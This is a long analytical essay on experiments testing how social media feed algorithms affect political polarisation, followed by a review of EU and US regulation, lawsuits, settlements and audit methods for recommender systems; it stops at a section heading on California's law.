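Meta and a group of academics ran several experiments during the 2020 US presidential election. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports that the academics had the final say on the analysis plan and took no payment, and that Meta could not block publication.

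That experiment included 23,377 American adults and lasted three months. For the treatment group, Facebook demoted everything from friends, pages and groups that seemed to share the user's politics. These sources made up 36.2% of what the treatment group saw, compared with 53.7% for the control group. The treatment group also saw less content with uncivil language and less content from sources that repeatedly posted misinformation.

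The users' attitudes did not measurably change. Nyhan and colleagues checked eight measures, including affective polarisation, how extreme people's views were and whether they believed false claims. They could confidently rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on each.

A second experiment, in 2020, tested newest-first feeds, which reduced the time people spent on Facebook and Instagram and showed them more untrustworthy content. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) found that people also saw more political content on both platforms and less uncivil content on Facebook. Again, the change had no detectable effect on polarisation or political attitudes. A third experiment reduced the number of reshared posts and did not change attitudes either, according to *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*,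 the Niskanen Center's interview with Andrew Guess.

These results are strong evidence against the idea that a modest change to a feed will quickly transform people's politics. They provide less evidence about hostile political posts, because none of the three changes targeted them. Political content made up only 6.9% of the median American user's Facebook views, so most of the posts that Facebook demoted in the first experiment were not political. Many of the posts that replaced them came from sources that leaned neither left nor right, and posts from political opponents increased only modestly.

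### Ten days of reranked hostility

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) describes an experiment that changed the ranking of hostile political posts in users' feeds on X. The researchers recruited 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans in the summer of 2024, in whose feeds at least 5% of posts were about politics or social issues.

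*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, describes the method. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including dislike of the other party, support for partisan violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. A post that expressed at least four of them counted as hostile. After three days of normal use, the extension changed the feeds for seven days. One experiment moved hostile posts lower in the feed and the other added more of them, each with its own control group.

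| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| People, including the control group | 727 | 529 |
| Hostile posts seen, compared with control | −91.2% | +23.1% |
| Warmth towards the other party afterwards | +2.11 points | −2.48 points |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.15 to 4.06 | −4.79 to −0.17 |
| Anger while using the feed (0 to 100) | −5.05 points | +5.13 points |

The thermometer result is a change in warmth towards the other party, not in the gap between the parties. The researchers found no clear difference between Democrats and Republicans, and no significant change in time spent, reposts or likes. Most participants (74.2%) noticed no effect on their experience of X, which makes it less likely that they gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

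The confidence intervals are wide: the effects that fit the data reasonably well range from almost no benefit from seeing fewer hostile posts to a benefit of about four points. A pilot with 70 people had suggested that the main study would almost certainly detect effects of 2 to 2.5 points, but the interval for the first experiment implies that it could reliably detect only effects of about 2.8 points or more. When a study is this imprecise, statistically significant results tend to overstate the true effect. Still, the two experiments moved warmth in opposite directions, as the theory predicts, which makes a fluke less likely.

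Nobody knows how long the effect lasts. Piccardi and colleagues surveyed people the day after the experiment, and by then the changes in anger and sadness were no longer significant.

Adding hostile posts also raises an ethical problem, because it made people angrier and sadder while they browsed. These participants had agreed to take part and the change lasted a week, whereas some TikTok users went without a safety fix for up to a year and were given no choice. Nyhan and colleagues avoided the problem by only reducing like-minded content, because earlier research had linked greater exposure to it with polarised attitudes.

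### Turning X's algorithm on and off

For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment using X's own feed settings. In the summer of 2023, they asked American users whether they normally read the recommended "For you" feed or the newest-first feed. They then randomly assigned each user to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. In total, 4,965 people completed the final survey.

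This produced two experiments. In one, some people who started on the newest-first feed turned the recommendation algorithm on, and in the other, some who started on the recommended feed turned it off.

Turning on the algorithmic feed moved people's views to the right. Compared with people who stayed on the newest-first feed, they were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans considered important, such as immigration and crime. They were also 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. On an index of all these views, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations. Republicans and independents seemed to account for most of the shift.

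Turning the algorithm off did not move people's views back. A small sample doesn't explain this, because the "off" experiment had about 3,760 people, compared with about 1,200 in the "on" experiment. The estimated effect of turning it off was close to zero and precise enough to rule out a reversal of 0.12.

The accounts people followed may be part of the explanation. The algorithm showed more posts by political activists and fewer than half as many by news organisations. People who turned it on were more likely to start following conservative activists. Gauthier and colleagues compared newest-first feeds after the experiment and found that conservative accounts supplied 60% more of the posts for people who had turned the algorithm on. A user who later turns it off still follows those accounts, and so still sees much of the same content.

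However, the two groups had chosen their original settings and may have differed in ways the researchers could not measure. For example, people who choose a newest-first feed may value control more and react differently to recommendations. Gauthier and colleagues found that the results held after adjusting for age, education and other background characteristics, but they acknowledge that they can't rule out unmeasured differences as an explanation. Also, only about 85% of participants said they stayed on their assigned feed always or most of the time.

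X's real algorithm changed what people thought about political issues, but it did not measurably change affective polarisation (how they felt about the parties) in either direction.

### Five new feeds on three platforms

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge, run by Stray and colleagues, was the longest of these field experiments. It lasted from September 2024 to February 2025 and used a browser extension to change people's feeds on Facebook, X and Reddit at the same time. The researchers held a competition for new ranking methods, chose three entries and added two of their own.

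The table shows the results in standard deviations. A negative number means less polarisation in the fourth column and a worse experience in the fifth. An asterisk marks statistically significant results, meaning chance alone would produce a difference that large less than 5% of the time.

| Arm | What the feed did | People | Polarisation | User experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Kept the platform's ranking | 2,729 | | |
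| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | 1,312 | −0.015 | −0.025 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moved down insults, threats and moral outrage | 1,400 | −0.042* | −0.016 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced the most political fifth of posts, mostly with ones that contradicted stereotypes about the parties | 1,391 | −0.020 | −0.064* |
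| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both Democrats and Republicans to value | 1,433 | −0.011 | −0.010 |
| Add News | Added posts from 95 reliable news outlets with varied politics, up to 15% of the feed | 1,444 | −0.044* | −0.068* |
| All five new feeds | | 6,980 | −0.027* | −0.038* |

The arms total 9,709 people, all of whom kept the extension for at least a week. The headline sample of 9,386 excludes people who had not completed the first survey.

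The polarisation index combines the feeling thermometer with questions about how comfortable people would be with friends from each party. On the thermometer alone, the gap shrank by about 1.5 points from an average of 40, just short of statistical significance. About half of the index's fall came from people feeling warmer towards the other side. The rest came from people feeling cooler towards their own side, which not everyone would consider an improvement.

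Pooling all five feeds, Stray and colleagues report that people spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. These figures may be unreliable because they nearly match the paper's figures for the two Uprank Bridging feeds alone, and a simple average of the five feeds gives an increase of only about 0.13 minutes on X. The results for individual feeds are clearer. Four increased time on X and reduced time on Facebook, while Diverse Approval cut time on X by half a minute.

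The user experience index was based on questions about whether people had recently learned something useful, made a meaningful connection, or seen something that upset them or seemed bad for the world. Add News and Challenging Stereotypes caused most of the decline. So the feed with the largest fall in polarisation also had the largest fall in user experience. A platform choosing only one of the five might reasonably prefer Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic, which reduced polarisation nearly as much with no significant effect on user experience.

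Several other outcomes did not change: well-being, empathy with the other side, support for partisan violence, beliefs about the other side's support for violence, and knowledge of the news. Add News did not increase knowledge of the news even though the researchers designed it to. General trust in other people rose slightly.

### Pooling, dropout and small doses

The researchers announced before the experiment that they would pool the arms, so the results did not influence that choice. Pooling gives a more precise answer to the broader question of whether feeds designed by informed researchers reduce polarisation on average, but it can't show which feed a platform should adopt.

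Only two arms had significant results, but the other three did not necessarily fail. If all five feeds had a true effect of 0.027, each arm would have had only about a one-in-three chance of reaching significance, given its reported precision, so on average between one and two would have done so. Inaccurate scoring may also have weakened Diverse Approval, since its team did not systematically check whether the language model could predict what both parties would value.

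Stray and colleagues registered ten primary outcomes in advance. If the outcomes were independent and the feeds had no real effects, there would still be a 40% chance of at least one false positive at the usual 0.05 threshold. The pooled polarisation result has a p-value of roughly 0.02, and the strictest common correction for ten tests would require 0.005. The decline in user experience would pass that stricter test. The correction may be too harsh for polarisation, since four of the five feeds were designed to reduce it, but the evidence that the new feeds worsened people's experience is stronger than the evidence that they reduced polarisation.

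About 17,100 people installed the extension, 9,386 made it into the main sample, and only 3,739 answered the final survey. People left the treatment and control groups at similar rates, so dropout is less likely to explain the difference between them. The one-week rule should not have biased the comparison either, because everyone used the normal feeds for at least two weeks before any change. But those who stayed may differ from most users. Recruiters contacted more than 250,000 people to find this sample, at a cost of over $400,000.

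Participants also had little exposure to the new feeds. The extension worked only on desktop computers, where participants spent an average of about five and a half minutes a day on Facebook, three on X and two on Reddit. Their phones kept showing the normal feeds. When Stray and colleagues excluded everyone who had used X in the two weeks before the change, the estimated fall in polarisation shrank to 0.015 and was no longer significant. That estimate is too imprecise to show that the new feeds work only on X, but it is also little evidence that they work on other platforms.

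### How many people a test needs

Researchers usually aim for 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a given size if it exists. To compare two equal groups with the usual 5% test, they need approximately:

people per group = 15.7 ÷ (effect in standard deviations)²

The 15.7 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the 5% test and 0.84 from the 80% power. The formula divides by the square of the effect, so detecting an effect half as large requires four times as many people.

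An experiment needs fewer participants if researchers also ask everyone the same questions before it starts. Much of the variation in polarisation comes from lasting differences between people, and researchers can use the earlier answers to remove that variation. If r is the correlation between earlier and later answers, the required number of participants is multiplied by 1 − r². With a correlation of 0.9, the experiment needs only 19% as many participants.

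| Effect | People per group, no earlier answers | With a correlation of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 390 | 75 |
| 0.12 | 1,090 | 210 |
| 0.027 | 21,500 | 4,100 |

A platform could therefore detect a moderate effect on teenagers' mood with a few hundred participants, but it would need thousands, even under good conditions, to detect an effect as small as the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's. About 53% of the challenge's sample, or some 5,000 people, answered at least one follow-up survey, and fewer than a third of them would have been in the control group. Given the precision Stray and colleagues report, the challenge had about a 60% chance of detecting a true pooled effect of 0.027. Its significant result may therefore overstate the effect, as with the ten-day experiment.

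These calculations count only people who give usable answers. If only 40% of recruits answer the final survey, a study that needs 4,100 people per group must recruit about 10,250 per group.

### Why the results differ

The Meta experiment on like-minded sources ruled out only effects of 0.12 or more, so its result is compatible with that of the later challenge, which found an effect less than a quarter of that size.

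Meta changed who or what determined the order of posts, while the ten-day experiment on X removed nearly all posts with several hostile attitudes. Participants in the X experiment also had more exposure to the treatment than those in the challenge. They spent an average of 44 minutes a day on X, and political or social issues made up 32% of what they saw. This could explain why a week of treatment seemed to have at least as much effect as months of the challenge's feeds, though the two studies' thermometer results are not directly comparable.

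The outcome measured also matters, because people may change their minds about a war or a criminal case faster than their feelings about a party they have supported for decades. That would fit the findings of Gauthier and colleagues, who saw changes in the first kind of attitude but not the second.

In *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025) give another reason why turning a feature off may show no effect. They compare such a test to asking long-time users of the language app Duolingo to stop for a week. Those users would still speak the language, but this wouldn't show that the app had taught them nothing. Likewise, people who have used a recommended feed for years may keep the opinions they formed and the accounts they followed there. If they do, we would expect the asymmetry found on X.

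Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that people in an experiment influence one another. Someone with a newest-first feed still sees posts that friends found through the algorithm and shared, so the control group's feed affects what the treatment group sees, which can hide a real effect. They conclude that experiments on individuals can't reliably measure how social media affects a whole society.

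This argument is a good reason not to treat the Meta results as proof that feeds are harmless, but it does not show that a hidden effect exists. It also applies to encouraging results. If experiments on individual users can't show how a feed affects society, the fall of 0.027 can't show how a better feed would affect it.

All these experiments took place in the United States, mostly around elections. Jennifer Allen and Joshua Tucker, quoted in Beckwith's *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X’s feed can alter political attitudes*, caution against generalising even between platforms: "What is true of Facebook might not be true of TikTok".

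### Whether the effects are too small to matter

A critic could accept the challenge's result but argue that it is too small to give a platform reason to act. The 1.5-point fall is less than 4% of the 40-point gap. With an effect of 0.027, a randomly chosen person from the new feeds would be less polarised than a randomly chosen person from the control group about 50.8% of the time, compared with 50% if the feeds did nothing.

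Researchers often convert such effects into years, which makes them sound larger. Affective polarisation in the United States has risen by about 0.6 points a year, so Stray and colleagues equate their result with reversing about two and a half years of the increase. The conversion gives a sense of scale, but it doesn't mean that the feeds undid whatever caused the rise. The three-year figure for the ten-day experiment also compares a change in warmth towards one party with a trend in the difference in warmth towards the two parties.

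The benefits of a smaller gap are also uncertain. Some scholars link affective polarisation to weaker support for democracy and to political violence, while others find little evidence for this. The challenge did not reduce support for partisan violence, so the case for acting can't depend on such a reduction.

A feed reaches all its users every day, at little extra cost. Stray and colleagues cite a review in which other methods of reducing polarisation, mostly one-off exercises, moved the thermometer by an average of 5.4 points. Such exercises are hard to repeat for millions of people and their effects may fade, whereas a ranking change can stay in place indefinitely. Stray and colleagues also expect a larger effect if a platform adopts the change for everyone, since people's friends would share less hostile material and creators would have less reason to produce it.

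Parts of this reply have support, but the most important parts are still predictions.

| Part of the reply | What the experiments measured | What they left unmeasured |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | Small average effects on volunteers using desktop computers | The effect on phones, and on ordinary users who did not volunteer |
| Friends' influence | The effect of changing one person's feed at a time | What happens when a person's friends get the new feed too |
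| Creators' incentives | Nothing, because creators' audiences barely changed | Whether creators would post less hostile material or learn to imitate whatever scores well |
| Persistence | An average effect while the new feeds were running | Whether the effect grows or fades over years, or lasts after the feed changes back |

The creator argument could matter most, but these experiments could hardly have tested it. About 7,000 people received new feeds, while Facebook alone had 231 million monthly users in the United States in late 2020. If participants were spread evenly, a creator with 100,000 American followers would have had about three of them in the experiment, too few to give the creator a reason to write differently.

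Stray and colleagues suspect that the effect they measured had stabilized, because users tend to adapt to a new algorithm within about three months. But their main estimate averages a survey before the election with one in January, and some of the new feeds had been running on Facebook for only one or two weeks when people answered the first. The average can't show whether the effect was growing or fading.

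If a tiny fall in polarisation matters because hundreds of millions of people would share it, then a slightly worse experience for the same people matters too. The best case for action would be a feed that reduces hostility without worsening users' experience. "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" is the most promising candidate, but one arm of one experiment is thin evidence for changing everyone's feed.

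A platform could test a new ranking by giving it to whole communities of connected users and leaving similar communities on the old one. Friends would then get the new feed together, and creators whose audience was mostly in one community would notice the difference. The platform would need to run the test for at least a year, survey people at several points, and publish in advance what would lead it to stop early.

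A test that assigns whole communities to each group needs many more people than one that assigns individuals, because members of a community resemble one another and so each adds less new information. Suppose each community has 1,000 members and 1% of the variation in polarisation is between communities. The test then needs about 11 times as many people. Detecting an effect of 0.027 would take about 237,000 people per group if the analysis did not adjust for their earlier answers. No university could recruit that many, but a large platform would need only a small fraction of its users.

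## Making platforms act through law and outside audits

A platform could test a safer feed, find that it works, and still keep the old one, partly because the safer feed would lose engagement. Moehring and colleagues note that some platforms tune their feeds for short-term clicks, likes and views. The 20% fall in time spent on Facebook's chronological feed suggests how much the usual ranking is worth to a business that sells advertising.

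A platform loses more from a safety measure when its competitors don't adopt it. Suppose two video apps each earn 100 a year. A cap on runs of similar videos costs an app 3, plus another 4 if its rival has no cap and some users switch to it. An app that adds the cap alone earns 93, but each app earns 97 if both add it. A rule covering both apps therefore removes more than half of the cost, but it has to be binding because either app could otherwise drop its cap and earn 104. Stonelake (2026) reports in *Meta's Agreed Child Safety Rules and How Congress Makes Them Law* that when Meta agreed to new protections for teenagers in August 2026, its top lawyer, C.J. Mahoney, warned that they would work only if competitors adopted them too.

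Liability can also discourage a company from testing its safety measures or adding new ones. New York's attorney general based new allegations on TikTok's own review of a safety test, so a company's lawyers may prefer that it not run such tests. Adding a protection also undermines any claim that the protection was impossible. Stonelake, a former Meta director who is suing the company, argues that Meta gave up that defence when it agreed to detailed rules.

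### From risk assessment to fine

The DSA combines duties that recur every year with a procedure for punishing companies that neglect them. For very large platforms, it works like this:

1. Risk assessment (Article 34). At least once a year, the platform assesses the serious risks of its service, including risks to minors, mental health and elections. It has to consider how its recommender system contributes to them.
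2. Mitigation (Article 35). The platform takes reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks. The law's examples include testing and adapting the recommender system.
3. Independent audit (Article 37). The platform pays an outside auditor to check every year whether it meets its duties. If the auditor finds faults, the platform has a month to report how it will fix them or why it won't.
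4. Data access (Article 40). Approved researchers can request internal data to study the risks and the measures against them. Regulators can also make the company explain how its recommender works.
5. Preliminary finding. If the European Commission suspects a breach, it investigates and tells the company what it thinks is wrong.
6. Reply. The company examines the Commission's file and responds. It can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding.
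7. Decision. If the Commission confirms the breach, it can order changes and impose a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. The company can challenge this in court.

The platform writes its own risk assessment and chooses its auditor, although the law sets rules on the auditor's independence. An auditor could correctly report that a platform assessed "extended use" even if nobody at the company counted how many videos about death a teenager saw in a row.

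The Commission based its case about TikTok's addictive design on the first two steps. In February 2026, it preliminarily found that TikTok had not properly assessed the harm from infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and its highly personalised recommender. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), the company had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spent on the app at night and how often people opened it. The Commission also thought TikTok's protections were weak, because users could easily dismiss the screen-time tools and parents needed time and skill to set up the controls.

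Investigators based these views on TikTok's risk assessments, internal data and answers to their questions, along with published research and interviews with experts on behavioural addiction. They wanted TikTok to phase out infinite scroll, introduce effective breaks, including at night, and adapt the recommender. They did not specify how to adapt it until November, with the separate finding on the "For You" feed.

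In July, the Commission reached a similar view of Facebook and Instagram, announcing that their addictive designs violate the DSA (Moon, 2026, *EU says Facebook and Instagram's 'addictive' design is illegal*). That month it also issued another finding against TikTok, about protections on minors' accounts.

The longer a case takes, the less likely the threat of a fine is to change a company's behaviour. Suppose a safer feed would cost a platform 3% of its European turnover a year, Europe supplies a fifth of its worldwide turnover, and a case lasts three years. By waiting, the platform keeps 1.8% of one year's worldwide turnover (3 × 3% × 20%). The maximum fine, 6% of worldwide turnover, would outweigh this if the platform thought it had more than a 30% chance of receiving it. A fine of 1% would not, even if it were certain. Outsiders can't do this calculation for TikTok because, according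 to Martin, neither it nor its parent, ByteDance, publishes its worldwide revenue.

### The European proposals of autumn 2026

The DSA leaves platforms to work out which changes are reasonable. Before the Commission published its next proposal, a senior official said a list of dos and don'ts could speed up enforcement (Brandstätter, 2026, *Online platforms could face child-safety dos and don’ts list, EU official says*).

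That proposal is the KIDS Act ("Keeping Internet Digital Spaces Accountable and Trustworthy"), which the Commission published on 17 September 2026. Most press coverage was about its minimum age of 15 for opening a social media account, but Dreyer points out in *Der geplante EU KIDS Act* that the longest part of the draft consists of design rules, which hardly concern content.

Article 9 would forbid social media and video platforms to design or run a service so that minors are likely to use it compulsively or too much, even if the company did not mean them to. A regulator would therefore not have to prove intent. The provision's examples include autoplay, endless feeds without meaningful breaks, and notifications meant to pull minors back (Galissaire, 2026, *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?*).

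Article 10 is about the recommender itself. According to Rijo (2026), in *EU KIDS Act sets 6-month deadline to disable existing under-15 accounts*, a platform's recommender would have to meet these conditions for minors:

- It gives "priority and primary weight" to preferences that users have explicitly stated.
- Recommendations based on implicit engagement signals, such as viewing time, are off by default.
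- It does not rely on personal data collected outside the service.
- It does not expose minors to suggested content that threatens their privacy, safety or security, including when the risk comes from seeing such content repeatedly.

Platforms would also have to measure quality, safety and mental-health outcomes. The condition on repetition could cover the grieving 15-year-old's feed.

Commission officials described the provision more loosely to reporters, as a ban on relying solely on engagement signals for children, and said the TikTok investigation had directly inspired it. A platform could satisfy a ban on relying "solely" on those signals by adding one survey question with a tiny weight. "Primary weight" is stricter but also open to abuse, because a signal that is usually absent has little effect even when its weight is large. If a feed gave topic choices ten times the weight of viewing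 time, nothing would change for a teenager who had never chosen a topic. Turning off engagement signals by default would protect that teenager, but "by default" seems to leave room for turning them back on, and an app could keep asking the teenager to do so.

These protections would apply to all users unless the platform had established that they were over 18. Regulators would enforce the rules for social media through the DSA's existing system, and large platforms would have to file audited compliance plans. The definition of a social network excludes messaging services, which Dreyer finds notable because many of the risks minors face from contact with other people arise on those services.

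The Digital Fairness Act, which the Commission proposed on 11 November 2026, also covers adults. According to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026), the two proposals put the term "addictive design" into the binding part of an EU legislative text for the first time. The Digital Fairness Act would require companies to let adults switch off features that encourage compulsive use. The draft described in *欧盟围堵算法成瘾* (张, 2026) listed autoplay, rewards for daily streaks, and notifications unrelated to the user's own activity. A user could turn all of these off and still get a feed that ranks posts by predicted engagement.

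A separate article would ban interfaces designed "in a manner that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers". EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that the ban would apply to every business with an online interface, while the DSA's similar rule covers only online platforms. The ban might stop an app from repeatedly prompting people to turn addictive features back on. The Commission could impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover, as it can under the DSA.

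The Commission's impact assessment estimates that the measures would prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, including the value of lost time, and cost businesses €678 million. The benefit estimate depends on how many people would use the switches. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026), a policy adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights objects that the proposal still leaves too much of the work to users. The low use of existing screen-time tools supports that objection.

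Neither proposal is law. The European Parliament and the member states have to agree on each text and may change it. If the Digital Fairness Act passes as drafted, it will apply 12 months after it enters into force.

### Verdicts and settlements in the United States

American states have begun to write their own rules, such as the California law that Rijo (2026) describes in *California fines platforms up to $50,000 per child served addictive feeds*. But most of the recent pressure on platforms has come from lawsuits.

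In March 2026, a court in Los Angeles held Meta and Google liable for psychological harm to a young woman known as K.G.M. and awarded $6 million. She had accused Facebook, Instagram and YouTube of addicting her from childhood, and the case concerned the design of the apps rather than particular posts. According to 张, she testified that filters and recommended content had deepened her worries about her looks, and the evidence included a 2015 Meta document about using teenagers' psychological weaknesses to keep them on its apps.

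The damages award did not itself require any change to a recommender, and $6 million is little to either company. But Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube face thousands of similar suits, and a thousand verdicts of that size would cost $6 billion. Clay Calvert, a media law specialist whom 张 quotes, expects a series of such verdicts to make companies rethink how they design their platforms and deliver content.

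A judge in New Mexico went further and ordered Meta to change its products and pay $567 million, on top of the $375 million in civil penalties a jury had already imposed, as Masnick (2026) reports on the website Techdirt. Meta had itself suggested many of the changes. Masnick, who criticises both Meta and the ruling, objects that judges know too little about product design to order such changes.

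On 26 August 2026, less than ten days into a trial in Oakland, California, Meta settled a larger case without admitting wrongdoing. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) puts the cost at up to $17.1 billion, payable to 52 attorneys general from states, territories and the District of Columbia. A separate agreement with Texas brings the possible total to about $18 billion, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026).

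Facebook and Instagram will set a combined default limit of two hours a day for users under 18 and will block most of their use between midnight and 6 a.m. They will also hide like counts and interrupt long sessions. By late December 2026, Meta must offer teenagers a chronological feed without personalised recommendations. An independent auditor will review compliance in five annual reports.

The chronological feed, the main change to what teenagers are recommended, is optional, and so are the limits on autoplay. As with earlier optional tools, it may be that few teenagers choose either. The two-hour daily limit reduces how much teenagers see, but it still allows 240 videos of 30 seconds each. If 78% of those were about grief, as in the sixth batch of the earlier example, a teenager would see 187 videos about grief in a day.

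Shahid (2026), in *Meta's Multibillion-Dollar Settlement Left a Lot to Be Desired*, rejects the popular comparison with the 1998 tobacco settlement, partly because Meta's algorithms, unlike cigarettes, keep evolving. This is a practical problem for a settlement whose terms last five or ten years, because Meta could meet every deadline and still retrain its ranking model many times.

Carville and Mekelburg report that $5.3 billion of Meta's payments will be due only if TikTok and Snap agree to similar changes and contributions. This condition addresses the competition problem in the two-app example, but it also gives states a financial reason to press Meta's terms on other companies. In *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, Keller (2026) found no precedent for a company paying officials to impose specific rules on its competitors.

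TikTok settled with Alabama a month later, on terms that sometimes match Meta's word for word. Alabama receives $116.2 million at once and another $183.8 million, more than 60% of the total, if enough other attorneys general settle with TikTok. A European official told reporters that the Alabama deal "does not go as deep" into the recommender system as the Commission's case on the "For You" feed.

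### How outsiders audit a feed

A regulator or court needs evidence about what a feed shows people. Outsiders can get it from test accounts, from users who donate their data, or from the platform's own records.

A test account follows a script, such as watching every sad video to the end, so auditors know exactly what the feed is responding to. But an unrealistic script can mislead them. In the grief example, grief made up 31% of the teenager's third batch. If a test account skipped the other videos after 3 seconds instead of 15, the figure would be 92%, and the auditor would greatly exaggerate the speed of a real mechanism. If the account watched every video for the same time, grief would stay at 10% and the auditor would find nothing. A platform might also recognise automated accounts and treat them differently.

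Donated data comes from real people, who install a browser extension or hand over a copy of their viewing history. It shows what they saw, but donors are rarely typical users. If one teenager in 200 has a feed dominated by harmful repetition, a representative group of 1,000 teenage donors would include about five of them. If those teenagers were half as likely as others to take part, the group would include only two or three. Extensions also tend to miss what people watch on their phones. A donated history can't show what the same person would have seen under a different ranking, unless researchers change the feed for some donors.

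Platform data gives auditors large enough samples. An auditor who draws 600 accounts at random from the logs has about a 95% chance of including at least one of those teenagers. Estimating their share to within 0.1 percentage points takes about 19,000 accounts, which a large platform can easily supply but an auditor would struggle to recruit as volunteers. The logs may also contain control groups, which would let an auditor compare feeds with and without a cap.

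However, the company decides what to record and how to label it. If its classifier files grief videos under "family", a count of sad videos will be too low. If the company has never asked teenagers how they feel, the logs will contain nothing about their mood. An auditor can check for missing records by running a few test accounts and looking for their activity in the data the company supplies. People outside the company can check the labels by classifying a random sample of videos.

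None of these methods reveals why a company ranks items as it does. *Recommendation Power* (Franck and Peitz, 2026) compares independent advice to users with fifteen other objectives a platform might have, from selling its own products to protecting its users. The paper notes that people often can't tell whether an item is prominent because it is relevant, because someone paid, or because the platform is steering them. Ranking also consists of continuous design choices, so it is harder to police than a single forbidden act. Rules about a feed's likely effects are therefore easier to enforce than rules about its purpose.

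### What each kind of rule can force

Platforms face legal duties to follow a process, bans on design features, and liability after harm. Each can lead them to comply on paper while barely changing the feed.

| Kind of rule | What it can force | What it tends to miss | How to comply on paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to follow a process, as in the DSA | A search for risks that no legislator foresaw, with written records | Harms that the company groups too broadly to measure | Rate a broad category of risk as "medium" and list tools that few people use |
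| Ban on a design feature, as in the KIDS Act | A fast change that anyone can check, such as turning autoplay off | Harmful features that are not on the list | Replace the feature with something just outside the definition |
| Liability after harm, as in Los Angeles | Compensation, and the release of internal documents at trial | Small harms to many people, which no single plaintiff can prove | Offer an optional protection and stop studying the problem |

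TikTok's advertising illustrates the problem with narrow bans. The DSA forbids platforms to show minors ads based on profiling. KInIT, a Slovak research institute, audited what TikTok showed minors and found almost no targeting in the ads covered by the law. But minors also saw videos with product placements, brand mentions and discount codes that carried no ad label. KInIT found that TikTok matched these to minors' interests five to eight times as strongly as the law allows for ads shown to adults. The researchers identified the unlabelled promotions with an automated tool that agreed with human reviewers about 90% of the time, so individual cases may be wrong, but errors of that size are unlikely to explain such a large gap. A feed rule could fail in the same way if it banned the use of viewing time and a platform switched to using how often someone replays a video.

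Process duties catch substitutes better, because a platform has to assess the replay signal too. But they work slowly, and the company is the first to decide what counts as a risk. The EU's guidelines on protecting minors fall between the two approaches. The Knight-Georgetown Institute calls them the first regulatory framework to distinguish implicit engagement signals from explicit user input, but they are voluntary. The KIDS Act would make some of them binding.

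Lawsuits can uncover documents that auditors and researchers would not think to request. A settlement usually cuts that process short. Meta's settlement ended the Oakland trial before Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, had testified (Jackson, 2026, *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*). In exchange, the states got an auditor and commitments with set dates, while the Los Angeles verdict brought only damages.

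A regulator could also require a result and let the platform choose how to reach it. For example, a rule might allow no more than one minor in 1,000 to see over 20 videos in a row on a listed subject, such as self-harm or extreme dieting. Ranking videos by replays instead of viewing time would not satisfy the rule if too many minors still saw such runs. The platform could still meet the target by labelling fewer videos under those subjects, so the auditor would have to do the labelling.

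## Answering the objections about free speech and who decides

An auditor can't count runs of videos on a listed subject until someone writes the list. If a government writes it, the rule may interfere with free speech, and if a company or a team of researchers does, users can ask who gave them the right to manage what other people read. These objections are serious for some of the measures described so far and minor for others.

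### Ranking as a form of speech

A newspaper editor decides which stories go on the front page, and in the United States the government may not overrule that decision. Platforms argue that they do the same thing when they rank a feed, because people at the company chose the criteria the computer uses to sort posts. If they are right, a law that tells a platform how to order posts is as objectionable as one that tells a newspaper what to print, however good its purpose.

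The US Supreme Court's decision in *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024) supports much of this argument. In 2021, Florida and Texas passed laws that limited how large platforms could moderate content. The Texas law barred them from removing, demoting or labelling a post because of its viewpoint. The platforms' trade associations asked the courts to strike down both laws entirely. The Supreme Court sent the cases back without a final ruling on whether either law was valid, because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered.

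But a majority of the justices also explained that when a platform uses its own content standards to decide which posts to show and in what order, as Facebook does in its feed, it makes expressive choices that the First Amendment protects from government interference. Texas wanted to correct what its politicians saw as a bias against conservatives. The majority replied that a state may not interfere with private speech "to advance its own vision of ideological balance". A law that ordered every platform to use bridging-based ranking would probably fail too, because it would also aim to improve the mix of views.

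In a footnote to the Court's opinion, Justice Elena Kagan wrote that it did not deal with feeds that respond "solely to how users act online", without any independent standards for content. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who agreed with the majority, added that the law might treat an algorithm differently if it simply shows people whatever it predicts they will like. She also asked whether a company makes an expressive choice when it tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and lets the tool decide what is hateful. Platforms that use language models to label posts may have to answer that question.

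### California's law on personalised feeds

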